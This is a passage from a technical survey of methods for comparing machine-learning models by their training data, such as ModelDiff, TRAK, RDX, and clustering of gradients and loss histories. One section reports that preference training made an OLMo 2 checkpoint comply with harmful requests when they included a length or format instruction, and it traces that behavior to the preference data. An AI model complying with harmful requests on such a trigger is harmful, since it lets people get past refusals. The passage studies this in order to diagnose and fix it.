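The new groups of images still shared the original features, so the algorithms depend on different training data even for images they label the same way. A list of disagreements would not include those images.

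The very high cosines are partly to be expected, however. On Living17 and CIFAR-10, both algorithms are right most of the time, so the filter keeps most of the images and the two analyses use nearly the same data. On Waterbirds, which has only two classes, a 25.5-point accuracy gap means that at least a quarter of the predictions differ. The filter probably removed a similar share of the images, which may be why the two Waterbirds directions changed most. The direction for faces moved a good deal, by about 42 degrees (a cosine of 0.740). It was the third component of its set, and if its variance was close to that of a neighboring component, removing images could easily have mixed the two.

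The control also doesn't rule out a simpler method, because two algorithms can both predict "spider" but with different confidence. One could average the margin for each test image over a few hundred models per algorithm, then look at the images where the two averages differ most. If models trained with augmentation are unusually confident about spiders on webs, this comparison might reveal the webs without datamodels. Shah and colleagues don't report it, but it would be a useful baseline because it takes much less computation.

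### The repetition with TRAK

Park and colleagues repeated the Living17 comparison using TRAK scores instead of datamodel weights, and again found the spider web. This took one hundredth of the total computation. The original study trained 240,000 networks for this comparison alone, so the reduction makes ModelDiff practical for many more people.

The result is surprising because TRAK scores match datamodel weights only loosely. On CIFAR-10, the average rank correlation between them was 0.26 when TRAK used 100 models and 0.19 when it used 20, counting only training images with a nonzero datamodel weight. A component combines the weights of many training images, so a common feature can probably be recovered even when the individual weights are inaccurate. If so, a rare feature that depends on a handful of training images would be harder to recover with TRAK.

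This is still only one comparison, and the researchers knew what the original study had found. Three of the four people who wrote the ModelDiff paper also worked on TRAK. No unrelated group seems to have published a test of ModelDiff. Shah's 2025 MIT thesis, which has the same title as the paper, describes the same three case studies.

A fast attribution method that works for one model may also fail for another. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) studies language models that pick up a trait, such as a preference for dogs, from training data that seems unrelated to it. The researchers ranked the training examples with several attribution methods, then trained new models on either the highest- or the lowest-ranked tenth. Which tenth they used made a substantial difference for Qwen2.5-3B, a small one for Llama-3.2-1B, and almost none for OLMo-3-7B.

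Anyone comparing two algorithms with TRAK should first measure its linear datamodeling score on each one, because errors in either set of vectors can look like differences between the algorithms.

### Comparing predictions

The simplest alternative is prediction agreement, the share of test images for which two models give the same label. It requires only the models' predictions, but the result depends largely on their accuracy. Two CIFAR-10 models with accuracies of 93.3% and 89.5% must both be right on at least 82.8% of the images, so they agree on at least that many. They can agree on at most 96.2%. Much of the agreement comes from easy images. Shah and colleagues cite work by Kristof Meding and others, who found that models differ more when trivial and impossible test images are removed.

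Agreement also needs a baseline from two runs of the same algorithm, since only disagreement beyond that level says anything about the algorithms.

A more informative approach is to describe where the outputs differ. *Interpretable differencing of machine learning models* (Haldar, Saha and colleagues, 2023) does this by fitting a human-readable function that predicts how far apart two models' outputs will be. This seems best suited to data whose inputs already have names, such as age and income. Pixels have no such names, so someone would first have to tag the webs in the photographs.

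Comparing outputs is the right choice when the outputs themselves are what matters. *Model ChangeLists* (Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues, 2024) describes companies that sell access to a model over the internet and sometimes update it. An update can affect any system that depends on the model's predictions, and the companies document such changes poorly. Customers usually can't retrain the model or see its training data, so they can't use datamodels. An earlier, unrelated method also called ModelDiff (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) has an even narrower purpose. It compares how two networks behave on test inputs to detect whether one reuses the other.

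Comparing the algorithms' predicted labels would probably reveal little about the spider-web shortcut in Living17. Both algorithms can correctly classify a spider on a web, and the shortcut causes an error only when a web appears without a spider. If the test set has few such photographs, the shortcut may cause almost no disagreement.

### Comparing representations

Another common approach is to compare what happens inside two networks, using their activations on the same images. Three methods are widely used:

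- Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for combinations of activations in one network that correlate as strongly as possible with combinations in the other.
- Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether the two networks treat the same pairs of images as similar.
- Model stitching attaches the later layers of one network to the early layers of another, with a small trained layer between them, and measures the accuracy of the result.

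Each of these methods measures overall similarity but doesn't identify a feature. Shah and colleagues, citing a 2021 study by Frances Ding, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Jacob Steinhardt, add that such measures don't always reliably detect differences in how models behave.

The formula for the linear version of CKA shows one way this can happen. Let A and B be the two networks' activations, with one row per image and each column shifted to have an average of zero. Then

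CKA = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ ‖BᵀB‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The value is 1 if the two sets of activations differ only by a rotation and a change of scale. Suppose the first network has one direction with 95% of its variance and a separate direction for webs with the other 5%, while the second network has only the large direction. CKA is then 0.999. The first network's output layer could still give the web direction a large weight, so that adding a web changes many of its predictions and none of the second network's.

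Newer methods look for the features behind such a score. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) extracts visual concepts from each network and shows which ones make the two similar or different. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Difference Explanations*, argue that extracting concepts separately works badly for similar networks, because the main concepts come out nearly the same. Their method, RDX, uses both representations at once:

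1. For each image i, rank all the other images by their distance from it, separately in each network. D_A(i, j) is the rank of image j in network A. Ranks make the two networks comparable even if their distances have different scales.
2. Compute G = tanh(γ(D_A − D_B) / min(D_A, D_B)) for every pair, where γ is a constant. A negative value means that the pair is closer in network A.
3. Turn these values into a graph with strong links between images that only network A places close together, and apply spectral clustering.
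4. Show a small set of images from each cluster.

Dividing by the smaller rank makes near neighbors count for more. If a pair has rank 500 in one network and 600 in the other, the difference is 100 and the ratio is −0.2. Ranks of 1 and 101 also differ by 100, but their ratio is −100.

Kondapaneni and colleagues ran the kind of test that ModelDiff lacks. They trained two networks on handwritten digits, some of them upside down. One network had to give upside-down digits their usual labels, and the other had to give them new labels. Only the first should place upright and upside-down digits close together, and RDX showed this for the digits 6, 7 and 9. In another test, they represented bird photographs by a model's scores for 112 named concepts, then deleted the score for spotted wings. RDX produced a set of images in which the reduced representation mixed spotted and plain wings. A standard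 method that extracts concepts from each representation separately gave nearly identical results for both, and those results were unrelated to spots.

RDX also scored higher than the older methods on the share of image pairs in the displayed sets that are closer together in one network than in the other. This is weaker evidence, because RDX chooses images by almost the same criterion. The researchers advise against optimizing this score, because two methods can have equal scores and highlight quite different things.

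RDX compares two particular networks, so a difference may come from the random seed instead of the learning algorithm. Repeating the comparison with several networks from each algorithm would help. The images RDX selects may also have little to do with the predictions. In a comparison on photographs of maple trees, only some of the groups matched differences in classification. RDX needs the distance between every pair of images. Kondapaneni and colleagues applied it to at least 5,000 images but haven't explored larger sets.

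On Living17, RDX might group the spiders on webs if the models trained with augmentation represented them as especially similar and the other models did not, but it would not identify the training photographs that led to the shortcut. Because RDX works with any embedding, one could also run it on two sets of datamodel embeddings. The clusters would then contain test images that depend on similar training data under one algorithm but not the other.

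### A single score from datamodels

Averaging the datamodel cosines from the previous section over all test images gives a single similarity score for two algorithms. On Waterbirds, Shah and colleagues found that ResNet-50s pre-trained on ImageNet were more similar by this score to pre-trained ResNet-18s than to ResNet-50s trained from scratch or pre-trained on synthetic images. What a network learned in pre-training seems to matter more here than its size. This fits the tests with yellow squares and faces, where pre-trained networks of both sizes responded similarly.

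The score relies on each coordinate referring to the same training image under both algorithms. CKA does not use this correspondence. In the first toy example, two test images depended mostly on training images of webs and two on training images of leaves. Suppose a second algorithm reverses this by swapping the weights for z1 with those for z3, and the weights for z2 with those for z4. The relations among the four test images stay the same, so CKA between the two sets of vectors is 1. The average cosine is only 0.18, because each prediction now depends on different training data.

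An average score of 0.75 might mean that every image has a cosine of 0.75, or that 80% of the images have 0.95 and the other 20% have −0.05. In the second case, the algorithms agree closely except on one group of images, and the histogram of cosines would show that group is worth examining. Without the previous section's correction for noise, the Waterbirds models trained from scratch could also look less similar to the rest partly because their vectors are noisier.

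### Choosing a method

| Method | What it would tell someone about augmentation on Living17 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction agreement | How often the labels differ, and for which photographs | Predictions from both models |
| CKA, CCA or stitching | How similar two networks are overall | Access to both networks' layers |
| RDX | Which photographs only one network represents as similar | One embedding per photograph from each network |
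| Average datamodel cosine | How far the algorithms depend on the same training photographs | Attribution vectors for both algorithms |
| ModelDiff | Which photographs depend on different training data, and which training photographs are involved | Attribution vectors for both algorithms, and someone to name the feature |
| Edited images | Whether adding a web changes the predictions, and by how much | A feature to test, and several models per algorithm |

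Anyone who already suspects a particular feature should start by editing images. Five hundred models per algorithm give precise averages, but a few dozen would probably be enough for an effect as large as the web's, and a control edit is more useful than hundreds of extra models.

Comparing predictions is the first step for an update to a model already in use, because users will notice changes in them. RDX is a reasonable next step if both networks are available and the question is about those two networks rather than the algorithms that produced them. CKA and similar scores are better for sorting many networks into rough families than for deciding whether two of them use the same features.

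ModelDiff is most useful when nobody has a hypothesis about how two algorithms differ, both can train on the same data, and it matters which training examples are responsible. Comparing average margins image by image is worth trying first, since it may reveal the feature with far less work. If it doesn't, TRAK is the obvious choice for computing the vectors for neural networks, as long as its scores predict the results of retraining about equally well for both algorithms. With many algorithms to compare, the average cosine can show which pairs differ most, so people need to name features only for those.

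## Grouping and comparing language models by their training data

The ModelDiff comparisons took 50,000 to 120,000 training runs per algorithm, which would be too expensive for a large language model. On Waterbirds, about one run per training example gave usable vectors. One of the studies below covers a training stage with 378,000 examples for a seven-billion-parameter model, so the same ratio would require 378,000 runs. Researchers who want to group or compare language models therefore compute vectors from one run or a few.

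A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and learns to predict the next one. The target example is usually one token together with the text before it, or a whole response to a prompt. The substitutes for datamodels describe such a target in different ways:

| Vector | What each coordinate stands for | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Datamodel | A training example | Thousands |
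| Gradient | A parameter | One |
| Susceptibility | A part of the network | One |
| Loss history | A moment in training | One to ten |
| Activation difference | An internal activation, or a training example after matching | One |

Most of these vectors don't show directly which training data a prediction depends on, so making that connection takes a further step.

### Clustering gradients and responses

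*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) proposes that language models learn a set of discrete skills and describes a way to look for them. The researchers took 10,000 tokens that a small model (19 million parameters) predicted correctly with a probability above 90%. They computed the gradient of the loss on each token, scaled the gradients to the same length, and applied spectral clustering to the angles between them. The scaling lets the method group things the model does well, whereas InfEmbed mainly separates out errors.

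Many of the 400 clusters were coherent, but not all. In one, the model had to continue a numerical sequence, and the correct tokens were different numbers. Most clusters, however, involved predicting the same token. When the researchers inspected these by hand, the examples usually shared a reason for the prediction as well. But examples with the same correct token tend to have similar gradients whatever the reason, because the last-layer gradient depends directly on which token is correct. Clustering the occurrences of one token at a time would remove this effect, just as clustering CIFAR-10 within a class removes the effect of the label.

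The method also assumes that each prediction uses only one skill, which the researchers call unrealistic.

A newer approach clusters tokens by their susceptibilities, the measure behind the earlier test with induction patterns. Here the change to the data is to make one token slightly more common after a particular text. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, define the susceptibility of a component C to token y after text x as

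χ = −Cov[φ_C(w), ℓ(w) − L(w)]

Here w is a set of parameters close to the trained ones, φ_C is a measurement of the component, ℓ is the loss on this token and L is the average loss. The covariance is over many randomly sampled values of w. The components are attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from one token to another. Each token's vector has one coordinate per head.

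The researchers computed these vectors for 780,000 tokens in a model with 14 million parameters, linked each token to its nearest neighbors, and searched for groups with few links to tokens outside the group. They found 510 interpretable clusters, including words like "thus" and "therefore", opening brackets after function names, and commas in lists of email addresses. The clusters stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

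Half of the clusters matched a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations into many simpler features. This is useful evidence because the two methods work quite differently. But neither method provides a correct answer for the other half, and many of these clusters contain only one token. Although the method is about changes to the data, the clusters don't identify any training documents.

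A coherent group can still combine several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) looked for circuits, which are small sets of connections that reproduce a model's behavior on a task. A circuit for addition failed on questions about which object is in which box, and a circuit for those questions failed on addition. Yet a circuit computed from an even mixture of the two tasks worked on both, scoring 0.92 and 0.70, where 1 matches the full model. Similarly, if removing some training data hurts a whole cluster of predictions, those predictions may still depend on different parts of the removed data.

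### Clustering loss histories

Another method records the loss on each example throughout training and groups examples whose losses fall at the same time. *Skill-it!* (2023) tested this on a synthetic reasoning task with known skills. The researchers trained a model ten times on different random mixtures of the skills and measured the losses at 120 checkpoints per run. Clustering these loss histories with k-means recovered the skills with 61.0% accuracy, compared with 38.4% for the trained model's embeddings and about 25% for a pre-trained model's embeddings. Varying the mixture probably helped because, like the random subsets used to fit a datamodel, it makes an example's loss depend on how much relevant training data each run contains.

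Clustering plain loss curves works badly when one prediction needs several skills. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) uses a small model that learns to add three-digit numbers as a test case. To predict a digit of the sum, the model has to add the right two digits and sometimes a carried 1. Clustering the loss curves separated the digits by position but did not separate sums with a carry from sums without one.

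Their method, POLCA, splits each change in loss among directions in the space of the model's parameters:

1. At regular intervals, find the directions in which the overall training loss curves most steeply, and keep each new direction orthogonal to the earlier ones.
2. Between two checkpoints, multiply the example's gradient along a direction b by the distance that the parameters moved along b. To a first approximation, this product is the change in loss due to b, and POLCA adds a second-order correction.
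3. Add up these changes over time, which gives each example one curve per direction.
4. Cluster the curves separately for each direction, after removing examples whose loss rises along it.

If an example's gradient is −0.5 along one direction and 0.3 along another, and the parameters move by 0.2 and 0.3 along them, the loss changes by −0.10 and +0.09. The total change is only −0.01, so the example's loss curve looks flat even though training along the first direction lowered the loss. The clustering runs separately for each direction, so the same example can belong to one group for its digit position and another for its carry.

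The table compares four kinds of history. A late breakthrough is a sudden improvement after step 1,000, when the overall loss curve is already flat.

| History | Highest share of carries in any cluster | Share of clusters with a late breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.514 | 0 |
| Change in loss | 0.524 | 0 |
| Change in loss, split by individual parameter | 0.792 | 0.019 |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 0.355 |

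The first two scores are close to chance. If all digits are equally likely, a carry reaches the tens digit in 45% of sums and the hundreds digit in 49.5%, so about half the sums in a random group would have carries. The 0.973 is somewhat inflated, because it is a maximum and POLCA produces a new set of clusters for every direction. But one of the two leading directions alone gave a cluster with 90% carries, which is hard to explain by picking the best of many clusters.

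Kangaslahti and colleagues also trained a model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One direction separated noun phrases that rename the noun before them from similar phrases in lists, and the loss on one group rose as the loss on the other fell. These results are harder to judge than those for addition because nobody knows the correct groups. POLCA needs frequent checkpoints and curvature calculations that take a lot of compute, so it would have to change before it could be used on a large model.

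Two examples can improve at the same time for unrelated reasons, so improving together doesn't prove that they depend on the same training data. For addition, this would be easy to test by retraining without any sums that involve a carry and seeing whether the loss rises mainly on the carry cluster.

### Matching changes in behavior to preference pairs

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) makes the connection to training examples directly. It concerns OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers released its training data and intermediate checkpoints. They first trained the model to imitate example responses (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). They then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the accepted response more likely relative to the rejected one.

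DPO had an unwanted side effect. Both checkpoints refused when asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor. The SFT checkpoint still refused every time when the request included the words "no more than 50 words", but the DPO checkpoint complied in 95 of 100 attempts. Adding an instruction about length, tone or format to other harmful requests had a similar effect.

The method describes both the change in behavior and the training data as differences between activations:

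1. Give a test prompt to both checkpoints and collect their responses.
2. Run both responses through the SFT checkpoint, average the activations over each response, and subtract the SFT response's average from the DPO response's. This is the behavior vector.
3. For each preference pair, run both responses through the same SFT checkpoint and subtract the rejected response's average from the accepted one's.
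4. Compute the cosine between every behavior vector and every pair's vector.

The result is a table with one row per test prompt and one column per preference pair, so each row has one coordinate per training example, as a datamodel embedding does. But the coordinate measures how much the pair resembles the change in behavior, and does not predict what would happen if the model were trained without the pair. A pair can have a high cosine similarity and still hardly affect training, because DPO makes only small updates for pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

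To find behaviors without naming them first, the researchers filled in this table for random test prompts and random preference pairs. They clustered the rows and the columns with Ward's method, which starts with each item in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups that will increase the spread within groups the least. Some clusters reflected changes in formatting or longer greetings. Two others contained harmful requests that the model had refused before DPO and complied with afterwards. The preference pairs rewarded compliance in one of these clusters but refusal in the other, even though the model learned to comply in both.

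This is a success for grouping, since nobody had to tell the algorithm to look for harmful compliance. However, the clusters mixed requests that had formatting instructions with ordinary harmful requests, and they showed a general rise in compliance but not its trigger. The researchers already knew about the trigger from looking at user prompts, and they don't claim that clustering alone would have found it.

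The retraining check also used that knowledge. The researchers generated 8,000 harmful prompts and kept the 150 that only the DPO checkpoint complied with, and only when a formatting instruction was present. They averaged the 150 behavior vectors and ranked all 378,000 preference pairs by their cosine similarity to the average. Then they changed the data, repeated DPO and measured harmful responses to 120 other prompts.

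| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Switch the accepted and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs with a response from four of the 20 models that wrote them | 84% |

Switching the responses probably has a larger effect because it turns each pair into an example of refusing. Switching them also slightly lowered scores on a mathematics test. The 84% isn't directly comparable to the other figures because it involves much more data. If the 20 models contributed equally, about 37% of the pairs would include a response from at least one of the four.

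When the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, this ranking worked better than rankings based on gradients or on another language model's judgments of toxicity. It cost about $30 to compute, compared with $320 and $500. But both alternatives did better when only a small number of pairs were removed. These results support using the vectors to trace a known behavior. Testing the clusters would require removing the preference pairs in one cluster and checking that the behavior in that cluster changes more than the behaviors in other clusters.

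### Where removing data has little effect

Similar methods have had mixed results on other models and traits. Dolci, the preference data for later OLMo models, has about 260,000 pairs. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that DPO on this data improves general performance but makes models less robust to some harmful requests. According to Ai2, which develops OLMo, part of the problem came from pairs whose preferred response encouraged compliance with such requests.

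Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, used activation differences to predict how DPO would change the values that Olmo 3 7B expresses. Their predictions, made without any training, had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes. That is high, but a longer account of the project, *Where do LLM values come from*, describes the overall prediction results as "somewhat inconclusive".

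The strongest counterevidence comes from supervised fine-tuning. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), tried to remove traits such as bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, and telling users that their feelings are valid. They used language models, probes, activations and gradients to choose which training examples to remove. For most traits, none of these methods did better than removing examples at random.

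This doesn't contradict the OLMo 2 result, because the training stage and the traits were different. Redundancy may explain the difference in results. If thousands of examples teach a model to use bold text, removing some still leaves enough to teach it, as with the 20 interchangeable photographs earlier. A preference pair also includes a rejected response, which makes it easier to isolate what the pair teaches.

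### Do influence scores find the right data?

Sometimes the source of an ability is known in advance, which allows a more direct test of the scores. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, arranged this for four grammatical patterns and for facts about the world:

1. Split the training text into sentences that contain the pattern and sentences that don't.
2. Train one model on all the text and another without the sentences that contain the pattern.
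3. Keep only the test questions that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
4. For each question, rank the training sentences by influence and count how many of the top ten contain the pattern.

For this ranking, the researchers scored each sentence by its influence on a correct sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", minus its influence on a nearly identical incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt herself". The models were versions of GPT-2 trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens, and each ranking covered about five million sentences. The table compares the best result from three influence methods for the largest models with the result from BM25, a standard keyword search.

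| What the model had to know | Share of the top ten containing it | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "there are all cars" | Up to 86% | Worse |
| Word order in questions | At most 51% | About the same |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negation | At most 51% | Worse |
| "Himself" or "herself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, general text | 35% | Worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | Worse |

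Many of the other sentences were still relevant, so a sentence without the pattern is not necessarily a mistake. For "the boy hurt himself", for example, "the boy hurt his knee" may also teach the model something useful. For facts, however, the gap is a problem for grouping. With the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, and 19% mentioned both. Two questions about Paris could therefore have similar vectors even if they ask about unrelated facts, because both depend on sentences about Paris.

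Subtracting the influence on an incorrect sentence also mattered. Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave similar results for some patterns but was not enough for reflexives or for words like "anymore". The correct-class margin used for image datamodels already includes a comparable subtraction. Vectors based only on a language model's loss do not, so they may reflect a sentence's topic more than the reason for a particular prediction. The difference between two possible continuations may be a better basis for clustering.

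Of the three methods, similarity between gradients with no correction for curvature was consistently the weakest. The 400 clusters of tokens were essentially based on this kind of similarity. K-FAC, which approximates the curvature one layer at a time, was the best for grammar.

Sindlinger and colleagues used one random seed and fairly small models, which are important limits. Facts were also hard to isolate, with only 52 in the general text and 261 in Wikipedia passing the third step. Redundant text and distractors are both common in real training data, and *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), which changes one property of the training text at a time, finds that each makes attribution less accurate.

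Finding relevant examples is also easier than predicting how they will affect a model. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied whether four models decline to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They ranked 64,000 SFT examples by influence on this behavior, selected the 1,600 at each end of the ranking, and retrained after removing the selected examples or doubling their weight. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes opposite to the prediction.

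They then kept the same prompts and replaced the responses with refusals to answer. The share of unanswerable questions that OLMo 2 7B declined rose from 46.9% to 59.7% with examples from one end of the ranking, to 63.3% with examples from the other end, and to only 50.2% with random examples. So the scores identified examples that matter for the behavior but did not reliably predict the effect of removing them. This may be enough for a rough grouping, but a comparison of two training procedures depends on the size and sign of the effects.

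### Influence scores from different checkpoints

Grouping has therefore worked at this scale, in the limited sense that clusters are often coherent and one set of them revealed a real problem in a model with seven billion parameters. Comparing two training procedures by their training data has not been shown to work at this scale. No one seems to have published a language-model version of ModelDiff in which the residuals lead to a feature and a test shows that only one procedure's models use it.

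Luo and colleagues argue that if one model were trained with each procedure, the difference between their influence scores would be hard to interpret. An influence score combines the gradients of the target and the training example with the inverse Hessian, and all three depend on the checkpoint. With a single parameter, for example, one checkpoint might have gradients of 0.5 and 0.4 and a curvature of 2, for a score of 0.10. Another might have gradients of 0.2 and 0.3 and a curvature of 0.5, for a score of 0.12. The second score is higher although both gradients are smaller, so the difference may reflect the curvature around each checkpoint more than the example.

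They asked only how rewriting a response changes its influence, so they compared both versions at the same checkpoint and changed only the training example's gradient. As a second check, they used the approach of *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), which samples parameters near a checkpoint and measures how the losses on a training example and a target vary together. They used the same samples for both versions. The rewritten responses scored higher throughout training, but each comparison was within a single checkpoint, so the results don't compare one checkpoint with another.

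Datamodel weights can be compared between models whose parameters and curvature differ, because each weight predicts an effect of retraining in units of the model's output.

Influence scores could therefore be compared across two training procedures if they accurately predicted the effects of retraining under both. Repeating the Living17 study with TRAK suggests that this can work for image classifiers. For language models, removing data has had inconsistent effects, so the scores may not be accurate enough.

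Comparing rankings removes differences in scale. Luo and colleagues found that OLMo 2 1B and 7B shared 41.5% of their 1,600 highest-ranked examples and 49.5% of their 1,600 lowest-ranked examples, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. However, between 12.5% and 15.2% of Gemma 3 4B's bottom examples were in the top sets of the other models. Some training examples may push Gemma's behavior in the opposite direction, which is the kind of difference ModelDiff is designed to find. But the models also differ in size and pre-training, and the scores did not reliably predict the direction of effects.

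It is also unclear how much two runs of the same model would overlap. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared scores defined by different reference checkpoints within a single run. The scores from step 140,000 and the final step, 143,000, had a rank correlation of 0.997, while much earlier checkpoints gave very different rankings. The exact stopping point therefore hardly matters near the end of training, but this comparison doesn't measure the effect of a new random seed.

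The method used on OLMo 2 could be adapted to avoid the problem when two procedures start from the same checkpoint. One could train a model with each procedure, then run both models' responses through the shared checkpoint. Every vector would then have the same axes, and every row of the table would refer to the same preference pairs. The rows would still measure only resemblance, so one would have to retrain to confirm any difference.

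### Comparing models without attribution

Other methods compare the models directly, without using their training data. One works well after narrow fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a single topic, such as false advice about baking cakes. Researchers run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 unrelated texts and average the differences between their activations at each of the first five tokens. They then convert each average difference into a list of related words, or add it to the fine-tuned model's activations as it generates text, which makes the output resemble the fine-tuning data. For the model trained on false baking advice, the words included "Cake" and "Culinary".

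The researchers tested this on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent used the words and sample texts to work out what each model had learned, and could also ask the models five questions. It identified the general subject for 97% of the models and gave a largely correct description for 60%. An agent that could ask 50 questions but didn't have the words or sample texts identified the general subject for 12% and gave a largely correct description for 6%.

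The signal seems to come from training too heavily on one subject. In a test on one false fact, mixing the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of ordinary text made the agent fail. Most real training data is much more varied, so these results may be of little use for comparing two general-purpose models. Comparing activations also requires shared axes, which a model and its fine-tuned version have but two separately pre-trained models don't.

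Searching for inputs on which two models disagree requires only their predictions. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Model-diff*, describe such a method, which is unrelated to ModelDiff despite the name. It works as follows:

1. Choose a range of low loss, so that the search covers text that a model considers plausible.
2. Start from random tokens and change them repeatedly to sample texts in this range for model A. Do the same for model B.
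3. Correct for the sampler's preference for very low losses, so that every text in the range counts equally.
4. Run each text through both models, subtract B's loss from A's, and count how many texts have each difference.

A model trained on code might assign "i=i+1" a much higher probability than a model trained on mathematics, where it is a false equation. The search could find such a text even if no benchmark contained it. Liu and colleagues checked the method on a toy problem and applied it to versions of GPT-2 and Llama. They found distinctive patterns when one model was a copy of another with noise added to its parameters.

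The main difficulty is the sampling, which takes most of the computation. As with RDX, a difference may also come from the random seed, and someone still has to work out what the texts have in common. For two models from the same checkpoint, prompts from such a search could replace the random test prompts in the table of preference pairs. The clustering would then focus on inputs where the models are known to differ, and researchers could use the columns to choose which training examples to remove in a retraining test.
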